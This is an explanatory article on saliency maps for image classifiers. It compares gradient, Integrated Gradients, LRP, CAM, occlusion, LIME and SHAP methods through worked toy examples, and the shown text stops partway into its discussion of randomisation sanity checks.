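# Saliency maps in image recognition and whether highlighted features explain a model's decision

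## What does a saliency map claim about a decision?

A saliency map is a grid of scores showing how much each pixel or region of an image mattered for one output of an image-recognition model. It usually appears as a heat map over the image, with bright colours where the scores are high. People use these maps to find out why a model gave a particular answer, such as whether a network that labelled a photograph "boat" was responding to the boat or to the water around it. (Vision scientists also use the term for a map of where people's eyes go first.) Saliency maps are the image form of feature attribution, which divides a model's output, or the credit for it, among the input features. Feature attribution is popular, but *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that researchers still do not agree on what a correct explanation would be.

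### Scores, gradients and baselines

An image classifier is a function from pixels to classes. A colour photograph goes in as a long list of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and one number per class comes out. That number is the class score, or logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a convolutional network, a model that passes the image through many layers of small learned filters. Theirs had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so it produced a thousand class scores for every picture. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities:

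$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The probability of "boat" rises when the boat score rises, but also when the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score for their visualisations so that only the class in question would count. Sankaran's course notes, *Saliency Maps* (2026), define the map using the probability instead. A finished heat map does not show whether it was computed from the score or the probability.

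The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), raising the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. As the step shrinks, the ratio of the change in score to the change in pixel value approaches the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives for all pixels. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, so the pixels don't have to be tested one at a time. Training also uses backpropagation, but to adjust the model's weights; for a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variables.

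To turn gradients into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour values, which leaves one number per pixel. Without the sign, a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. Other maps keep the sign and use red for support and blue for opposition, a convention that Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. One common recipe stretches each map so that its top values reach full brightness, however small the underlying gradients were. A viewer can then use brightness to compare pixels within one map, but not to judge whether any of them mattered much.

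Saying how much a pixel contributed to a decision requires a point of comparison, which a gradient does not need. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the way people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The values that stand for an absent feature are called the baseline, and for object recognition the paper recommends a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, such as the average input, a sample from the training data or a blurred copy of the picture. The choice affects the result. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, a method that multiplies by the difference from the baseline can give no credit to the black pixels of a black camera, although those pixels very likely helped the model recognise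 it. Filling a missing patch with a picture of a dog changes the question to why the model chose "cat" rather than "dog".

Saliency maps are about as old as the deep networks they were made to explain. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (November 2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image to learn which ones the classification depended on. Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps a month later. They expected the strongest pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, their boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network had not been trained on object positions. Many more methods followed, and in 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that a map could show a doctor which part of a scan had led to a model's recommendation. A well-known case from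 2021, involving chest X-rays, is described below. Today a map takes a few lines of code. Sankaran's notes from April 2026 use a standard software library to make one for a photograph of a cockatoo. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions.

### From a bright patch to a reason

People usually infer an explanation from a saliency map in several steps, which tend to run together. Someone computes a map for the class the model chose. The viewer recognises something in the cluster of brightest pixels, such as an ear, a mast or a label, and takes it to be the dominant pattern that determined the output. Finally, the viewer gives that pattern as the reason for the decision, writing that "the model classified this as a boat because of the mast".

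Saliency maps sometimes work very well. Sankaran describes how DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used deep networks in 2021 to distinguish chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people. A saliency map highlighted a tag in the top right corner that was specific to one hospital. Because the share of COVID-19 cases differed between hospitals, the tag predicted the diagnosis. The network had learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations the model is meant for. Finding this out before anyone relies on the model is valuable. But the map showed only where the tag was. A person had to recognise it and know enough about the data to see why it predicted the disease.

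Even the numbers in the grid need interpretation. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, ask what the scores mean. They point out that readers tend to assume, without saying so, that a score of zero means the input was irrelevant, that an input with a score of 8 is twice as relevant as one with a 4, and that a 5 in one image means the same as a 5 in another. The first assumption had already failed in their earlier experiments on small logical datasets, where many methods gave scores above zero to inputs with no bearing on the answer.

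### Four readings of one map

Suppose the map is accurate, in the sense that the software computed what it should have. A reader can still take it in at least four ways:

- **Sensitivity:** a small change to these pixels would change the class score a lot.
- **Contribution:** these pixels supplied this much of the score, compared with a baseline.
- **Cause:** the model chose this class because of these pixels, and would have chosen another without them.
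- **Reasoning:** the model works by detecting this pattern and deriving the class from it.

A very small example is enough to pull them apart. Take a picture with three regions, each with a single brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white): water at 1, a grey hull at 0.5 and a dark, thin mast at 0.05. A toy classifier has two classes and computes

$$\text{boat} = 3\cdot\text{water} + 2\cdot\text{hull} + 10\cdot\text{mast}, \qquad \text{lake} = 3\cdot\text{water} + 0.8$$

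The boat score is 4.5 and the lake score 3.8, so the answer is "boat".

| Region | Gradient of the boat score | Contribution against a black baseline | Answer if the region turns black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 3 | 3 | boat (1.5 against 0.8) |
| Hull | 2 | 1 | lake (3.5 against 3.8) |
| Mast | 10 | 0.5 | boat (4.0 against 3.8) |

When a linear model labels an image "boat" rather than "lake", a sensitivity map may be brightest on the mast and a contribution map on the water, which in this example supplied two thirds of the boat score. The hull is the only region whose removal changes the answer. All three results are correct, and they differ even though a linear model is the easiest case. The water's contribution is large because the contribution map explains only the boat score. The water adds just as much to the "lake" score, so it doesn't affect the choice between the two labels, and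 a map of the probability would leave it blank.

The baseline matters just as much. Against a white baseline, the water contributes 0, the hull −1 and the mast −9.5, so the water goes from the largest contribution to none. The causal result also changes, since the answer stays "boat" when the hull is painted white instead of black.

The difference between sensitivity and contribution is well known, and Ancona and colleagues illustrate it with money. If capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second, an extra dollar earns much more in the second. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a geoscience study, notes that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while contribution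 is measured in units of output. Unlike this toy model, real networks can also have responses that level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient is zero at an input of 2, even though the input is the only thing that raised the output.

The causal reading requires more than either of the other two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they need: that two things go together, that changing one changes the other, or that in this particular case the outcome would have been different. Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to support a stronger one. They examined 185 claims from the research literature on language models and found that roughly half (47% to 54%, depending on how one counts conventional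 phrases) were worded in a way that could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. For image classifiers this is perhaps a little severe, since anyone can blacken the hull and run the model again, which is a real intervention on the input. That test shows what the model would do if the hull were black, but what it would do if there were no hull is undefined until someone decides what to put in its place, a problem that formal definitions of cause also have to deal with.

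The most ambitious reading of a saliency map is that it describes the model's reasoning. The toy model shows why this is ambitious. One network could first combine hull and mast in an internal unit and then add the water, while another could combine water and hull and then add the mast. Both would give the same scores for every possible picture, so their gradients, their contributions and their answers after any removal would all match. Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom of implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions. This is reasonable because training can settle on either version by accident, and a user would not want the map to depend on that. But a map that obeys the axiom cannot distinguish between two ways of computing the same function. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*,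 find that much of the research on evaluating explanations assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Anyone who accepts this assumption can reply that there is nothing further to distinguish and that the map does describe reasoning, but "reasoning" then means only the relation between inputs and outputs.

### A fact about what, and convincing to whom?

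The toy classifier's weight of 10 for the mast is a fact about the model, while the tendency of boat photographs to contain masts is a fact about the data. One can be true without the other, because a network may ignore a useful clue or respond to a feature that predicts nothing. A developer who wants to repair a model needs the fact about the model, but scientists often also want to learn about the world. Sankaran mentions a model by Labe and Barnes (2021) that guesses the decade from the output of climate simulations, and whose map highlighted the North Atlantic. To learn about the climate from this map, one has to believe both that the map accurately describes the model and that the model accurately reflects the climate.

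A saliency map may also mostly reflect the image. Sankaran requires that a map depend on the trained model and not merely on structure in the image, but maps can fail to meet this requirement. In the experiments in *Feature salience* (2026), maps marked conspicuous watermarks about equally strongly whether or not the watermarks had been informative in training.

A viewer cannot detect such a failure by inspection, since a map that follows the outlines of the object will look right. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how well it agrees with what the model computes. Suppose the map for a photograph of a boat highlights the water. The map is faithful if the network relies on the water and wrong if it relies on the hull, but it looks the same in both cases, and a viewer who prefers maps that highlight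 boats will reject it in both. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods that match their expectations over methods that may be closer to the network's behaviour.

A saliency map can help its users without showing what drove the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged explanation system, which highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that looked better and make better decisions, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with the output. Human judgement therefore measures only how plausible an explanation is. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful to the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

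A map can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will always fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to refute explanations this way and ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, for particular models and particular kinds of input. Mucsányi and colleagues, who are quite critical of gradient maps, grant that most attribution methods aim only to show that some features mattered more than others in a decision, and that the gradient gives the true response to tiny, separate changes in each pixel. But they deny that this amounts to a list of the true causes. In the boat example, the gradient map describes sensitivity exactly, but anyone who used it to choose which region to black out would start with the mast and see the answer stay the same.

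## How are the maps computed?

The boat classifier above was linear. On functions that level off, the methods for computing saliency maps drift much further apart. Two patches are enough to show it. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of a cat's left and right ear, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the "cat" score be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The network takes the brightness of the two ears, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. It has one hidden unit, $h = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and outputs the score $1 - h$. The function $\max(0, u)$, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score therefore rises with the total brightness until the total reaches 1, and then stays flat. It is 0 when both ears are black and 1 when either or both are white, so each ear is enough alone.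 The picture to explain is $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used this same network to criticize the methods of their day in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

### Gradients, raw and modified

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues gives the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the score

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|$$

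where $k$ runs over the three colours. Their justification starts from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The map therefore marks the pixels that someone would have to change least to move the score most. At $(1,1)$ the total brightness is 2, well out on the flat part, so both derivatives are zero and the map is blank. As an account of small changes this is right, because making either ear slightly darker does nothing.

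Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives gradient times input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the gradient multiplied by the pixel value is exactly the amount $w_i x_i$ that the pixel adds to the score. The product estimates the pixel's contribution relative to a black baseline, which the user doesn't have to specify. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept this argument in *SmoothGrad* but warn that the multiplication can copy the photograph into the map, because a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. For the two ears, the gradient is zero, so the product is too.

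Raw gradient maps of photographs look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at very small scales. They followed a short line from one image to another that people could not tell apart from it, and the derivatives for a single pixel swung considerably along the way, although the network classified every image on the line correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradients:

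$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_s), \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

On Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs, noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 samples made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged clarity by eye because there was no known right answer, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would hide something true. SmoothGrad is correct in a precise sense, which Sarpong and Commey explain. The average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at each image is the mean over its noisy neighbours. Averaging absolute values instead, as their own formula for SmoothGrad does, destroys this property.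 In the example of the two ears, noise of 20% brings the total brightness below 1 in about one sample out of 5,000, so a map from 50 samples will almost certainly be blank too.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit was on when the network processed the image. The earlier deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus goes by the signal instead and lets it through only if it is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) combines the two conditions:

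$$R^{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[u > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{\text{above}} > 0] \cdot R^{\text{above}}$$

Here $u$ is the input to the ReLU and $R$ is the signal travelling back towards the pixels. The aim was to show what activates a unit high up in the network, and blocking negative signals excludes the neurons that would reduce its activation. The resulting maps are much sharper than gradient maps. But the paper notes that they are not true gradients, and it is hard to say what they measure. The randomisation tests below examine whether the sharp lines come from the trained weights at all. In the example with the two ears, the hidden unit is off and the signal reaching it is −1, so both conditions fail and the map is blank again.

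### Integrated Gradients and the axioms

All these methods look only at the picture itself or its close neighbourhood, where the score is flat. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, follows the picture as it fades in from the baseline $x'$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

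The result is how much of the score's total change came from pixel $i$ during the fade. Halfway through, both ears have brightness 0.5 and the score has reached 1. Each derivative is 1 until that point and 0 afterwards, so the integral for each ear is one half.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps. With 20 steps, each ear in the example gets 0.45, if the software treats the gradient at the corner as zero, as is usual. The two values add up to 0.9 instead of 1, a sign that 20 steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total this way, and found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5% of the correct value. They also tested the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. It marked a few small spots that looked like lesions, with positive values around the rim and negative values inside. They concluded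 that the network attends to the lesion's boundary.

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at this integral by writing down axioms, properties that any reasonable division of credit should have, and looking for methods that satisfy them. They started from axioms because experiments were hard to interpret. When a map looks wrong, the fault may lie with the map or with the model. Deleting the highlighted pixels doesn't settle it, since the score may fall merely because the network wasn't trained on images with holes in them. They report that no empirical test they could think of separated these possibilities.

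Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They consider it clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as with an insurance premium, and not just to pick a label. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. For example, an attribution of 0.5 represents half a point of the score.

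Sensitivity has two parts. If the image and the baseline differ in one feature only and the scores differ, that feature must receive some credit. And a feature that the function does not depend on must receive none. Raw gradients break the first part whenever the response has levelled off. (For the two ears the first part is silent, because both features differ from the baseline. Completeness is the axiom that rules out a blank map there, since the credit has to add up to 1.)

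Linearity means that if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its map should be the same weighted sum of their maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates this with ensembles, in which several models vote. Linearity is also useful for comparing classes. In the boat example, subtracting the "lake" map from the "boat" map gives each part's contribution to the boat score's lead over the lake score: 0 for the water, 1 for the hull and 0.5 for the mast.

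A theorem by Friedman, from economic research on sharing the cost of a joint project, implies that the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the second part of sensitivity and implementation invariance (equal attributions for networks with equal outputs) are those that integrate gradients along some path from baseline to image. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths allows other solutions, including the Shapley value described below. The axioms also don't determine the baseline, so someone who accepts them all must still decide how to represent a missing feature, such as an ear.

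### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, begins with the score at the output and hands it back layer by layer, so that each unit divides what it has received among the units that fed it. In the basic rule the shares are proportional to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} \, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$. The sum in the denominator includes $j$'s constant term, or bias. $R$ is the relevance, and its total is the same in every layer, apart from what the biases absorb. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes a common variant that weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count.

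An LRP map is meant to show how much of the score came from each pixel. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that in networks built from ReLUs, the basic LRP rule reduces to gradient times input. In the two-ear network, the hidden unit is off, so the constant 1 at the output receives all the relevance and the ears receive none.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT passes back differences from a reference picture instead of the score itself. For a unit with a single input, its main rule replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. Between the black picture and the white one, the hidden unit's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, a ratio of one half. Each ear accounts for half of the fall in the input, and since the network's output subtracts $h$, each ear gets +½. The calculation takes one backward pass, whereas Integrated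 Gradients needs dozens.

The price, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, is implementation invariance. Derivatives obey the chain rule, so it does not matter which intermediate steps a network takes, but ratios of finite changes do not in general. They constructed two small networks with equal outputs on which LRP and DeepLIFT each gave two different answers. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list the main DeepLIFT rule and the standard LRP rules as invariant. The ears suggest that this is too generous. For brightnesses between 0 and 1, the formula

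$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

always gives the same score as the original. Under the LRP rule that counts only positive contributions, the original network gives the ears 0 each and the rewritten one gives them ½ each. How bad this is depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to divide the credit for an output should be bothered by it, while someone who wants to trace the steps of the computation could reply that the steps really are different.

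### Heatmaps from the last convolutional layer

The soft red and blue blobs in many published figures come from class activation mapping, or CAM. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. CAM was made for networks that average each feature map $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

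$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k, \qquad M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The map $M^c$ is the same sum before the averaging. In such a network, the class score is the mean of the map (plus a constant, if there is one), which is about as direct a link between map and output as any method here offers.

Most networks don't end that way. *Grad-CAM* (2016) therefore takes the weights from gradients, averaged over each feature map, and keeps only the positive part of the result:

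$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

On a network of the older type, this gives the positive part of the CAM map, up to scale. On other networks, it shows roughly where the last layer found patterns that raise the class score. The convention is to use the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between meaning and position. This choice still loses much of the detail about position. In the network of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, the top convolutional layer ended in 6 by 6 grids for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covered a square about 37 pixels wide. The smooth outline of a finished heatmap comes from enlarging such a grid.

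If the two ears are two cells of one feature map, the gradients are zero, the weight is zero, and Grad-CAM is blank. Averaging can also remove a feature map whose gradients are not zero. If a map is equally active in two cells, with a gradient of +1 in one and −1 in the other, the average is 0 and the map vanishes from the explanation, even though a small change in either cell would change the score. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this cancellation by multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a single weight per feature map assumes the map matters equally everywhere. It proves that weights whose spatial pattern is estimated from the gradients have a worst-case error no larger than that of Grad-CAM's weights when predicting how the score responds to small changes in the feature maps. The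 difference matters most for small targets such as tumours, because averaging dilutes their gradients with those of the surrounding tissue.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion requires no access to the inside of the network. Someone covers a patch $p$, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image to find out whether their network recognised objects or only their surroundings. In one photograph, covering a dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and if the ball next to the dog stayed visible, the prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the test showed that the classifier's output depended most on the wheel, even though the strongest feature map in the top layer responded to the lettering.

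Blackening one ear leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives each ear 0. A square large enough to cover both ears would lower the score by 1. The size of the square therefore determines whether the ears appear on the map, and no size is neutral. *Grad-CAM* compares occlusion maps made with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness, both of which describe how the map looks.

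RISE covers many places at once. It generates $N$ random masks $z$, in which $z_i = 1$ means that pixel $i$ stays visible (with probability $p$), and averages the scores of the pictures in which the pixel was visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(x \text{ masked by } z^{(n)}\big) \, z_i^{(n)}$$

If each ear is visible half the time, RISE gives each ear a value of 1, because one visible ear is enough for the full score. A patch of wallpaper that the model ignores gets 0.75, because at least one ear is visible in three quarters of the pictures. RISE values are therefore meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a value of 0.75 does not mean that the wallpaper is three quarters as important as an ear.

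LIME also uses random masks, but fits a simple model to the results. It looks for a linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ that predicts the network's score from which parts are visible:

$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi_x(z) \big( f(x \text{ masked by } z) - g(z) \big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for pictures that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. For images, the parts are usually segments of neighbouring pixels. Each coefficient shows how much its part raises the score on average across the altered pictures. With equal weights and no penalty, the four possible pictures of the two ears give coefficients of ½ each. As the weight on the picture with no ears falls towards 0, so do both coefficients, because the score is 1 in the other three pictures. LIME can therefore agree with Integrated Gradients or with occlusion, depending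 on the weighting, which few readers of the map will see.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Feature attribution treats the features as participants and the class score as the proceeds. A value function $v(S)$ gives the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is what it adds to the features already there, averaged over all orders in which the $d$ features could arrive:

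$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

If the left ear is added first, it contributes 1 and the right ear contributes nothing. If the right ear is added first, it contributes 1 and the left ear contributes nothing. Each ear's average contribution over the two orders is ½.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity and symmetry while giving no credit to a participant who never adds anything. Integrated Gradients is based on nearly the same axioms, but the two methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with zeros as the baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value throughout the fade from the baseline and therefore determines the output. The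 Shapley value gives each feature one half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results.

An exact calculation requires the score for every subset of features, $2^d$ in all, and even an image of 100 by 100 pixels has $d = 10{,}000$. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a framework with several ways of getting there more cheaply. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, solves LIME's regression without the penalty and with one particular weighting:

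$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\, |z|\, (d - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible features. The weight is infinite for the complete picture and the empty one, so the fit has to match both exactly, and completeness follows. Solved over all masks, the regression returns the Shapley values themselves; in practice software samples a small fraction of the masks and gets an estimate.

### Maps for vision transformers

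A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. In every attention layer, each token takes in a weighted average of information from all the others. The weights form a table $A$ showing how much each token drew from each other token, and it is tempting to read that table as a saliency map. Attention rollout combines the tables of all $L$ layers:

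$$\tilde A = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big)$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the connection that carries each token past the attention step unchanged. The result traces how information from the patches could have mixed on its way to the output. The formula contains no class score, so the rollout is the same for "cat" and "dog". It depends entirely on the network's internals, so it can't be computed for the two ears from the function $f$ alone. Quite different attention weights can also lead to nearly the same prediction, a weakness that Sarpong and Commey review. Defenders such as Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention can still be one plausible explanation without being the only one.

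Relevance propagation makes the map depend on the class again. Its rules have to be changed for transformers, because the attention weights and the averages used to rescale tokens both depend on the image, and each dependence breaks the conservation of relevance. *Playing the Network Backward* describes the current workarounds. Conservative propagation (2022) and DAVE (2026) treat the attention weights as fixed numbers and pass relevance only through the information that the tokens exchanged. AttnLRP (2024) also passes relevance through the calculation that produced the weights. Maps from the first two methods explain the output given where the network attended, but not why it attended there.

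The paper's own method, which recasts the backward pass as a game between two players, also holds attention fixed. On the transformer ViT-B/16, sending full gradients through the attention block instead lowered the method's localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. That score measures how well maps fall on the labelled object, so the drop is weak evidence about which version is closer to the model's computation. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP work on transformers without modification because they need only the model's outputs.

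### Four correct answers and five choices

The methods give different results for the two white ears, and all of the results are correct. The gradient is zero because slightly darkening an ear doesn't change the score, and removing one ear has no effect while the other stays. Integrated Gradients gives each ear one half because each accounts for half of the rise in the score as the whole picture fades in from black. Shapley values also give each ear one half, because when the ears are added one at a time in random order, each adds half a point on average. The removal test is the right one for finding out whether the model would cope with a hidden ear, while dividing up the score requires Integrated Gradients or Shapley values.

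The ears matter, but a second function makes it less clear that the methods giving one half are better. Let the score be $x_1 x_2$, so that the model needs both ears.

| Method, at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ | Either ear is enough | Both ears are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Removing one ear | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

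Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for both models. Completeness requires the credit to add up to 1 in each model, and symmetry requires it to be split evenly between the ears, so the scores can't show how the ears work together. The gradient and the removal test give different results for the two models.

Sarpong and Commey argue that every such map depends on choices like these, stated or not, and that five of them determine what the map means. Changing any of the five can change the result for the same two ears and the same model.

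| Choice | What it settles | Effect in the either-ear example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the score is when a feature is absent | Shapley values can fall from ½ to ¼ each |
| Reference | Which picture to compare with | Starting from one white ear, Integrated Gradients gives 0 and 0 |
| Path | How to get from the reference to the image | Brightening the left ear first gives it all the credit |
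| Perturbation distribution | Which altered pictures to try, and how much each counts | LIME gives anything from 0 to ½ each |
| Conservation rule | What to pass back through the layers, and in what shares | LRP gives 0 each, DeepLIFT ½ each |

The value function is the least familiar of the five. One option is to paint the absent ear black, and another is to leave it unknown and average the score over pictures that match the visible part. Suppose that in the data the two ears always match and are white or black equally often. Then one white ear implies the other, so the expected score is 1 when one white ear is visible and ½ when neither ear is. The remaining ½ is split equally, so each ear gets ¼. The second option avoids pictures that never occur, such as a cat with one black ear, but it can credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one that the model uses.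 Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree about which option to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend painting over absent features in almost all cases, because the alternative confuses association with causation, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that painting over tests the model on impossible inputs.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from this that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their choices. This principle seems right, but their list of choices omits the layer that a Grad-CAM map comes from. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested that choice in 2026 by combining the last layer with finer ones. The share of maps whose brightest point hit the target rose by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

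## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the maps from some popular saliency methods hardly depend on what the model has learned. They introduced the randomisation test, which replaces a model's learned weights or its training labels with random ones and checks whether the map changes. One of their examples is a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for the trained network as for a copy with random weights, so the map can't show what the network learned about bones.

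### Random weights and random labels

The main experiment used Inception v3 and ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a photograph, replaced the weights at the top of the network (the part that produces the class scores) with random ones, and computed the map again. They worked down towards the pixels in 17 steps, until no learned weights were left. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, with similar results, and repeated the test on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

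The second test used new networks trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on their training images. Because a digit's shape doesn't predict its shuffled label, such a network has to memorise those images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If a map reflects how digits relate to their labels, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

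The study used four measures of similarity to see how much a map had changed. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one computed with the signs of the scores and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of two pictures for brightness, contrast and structure. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in each part of the map. Comparing gradient maps with pure noise gave scores near zero on all four.

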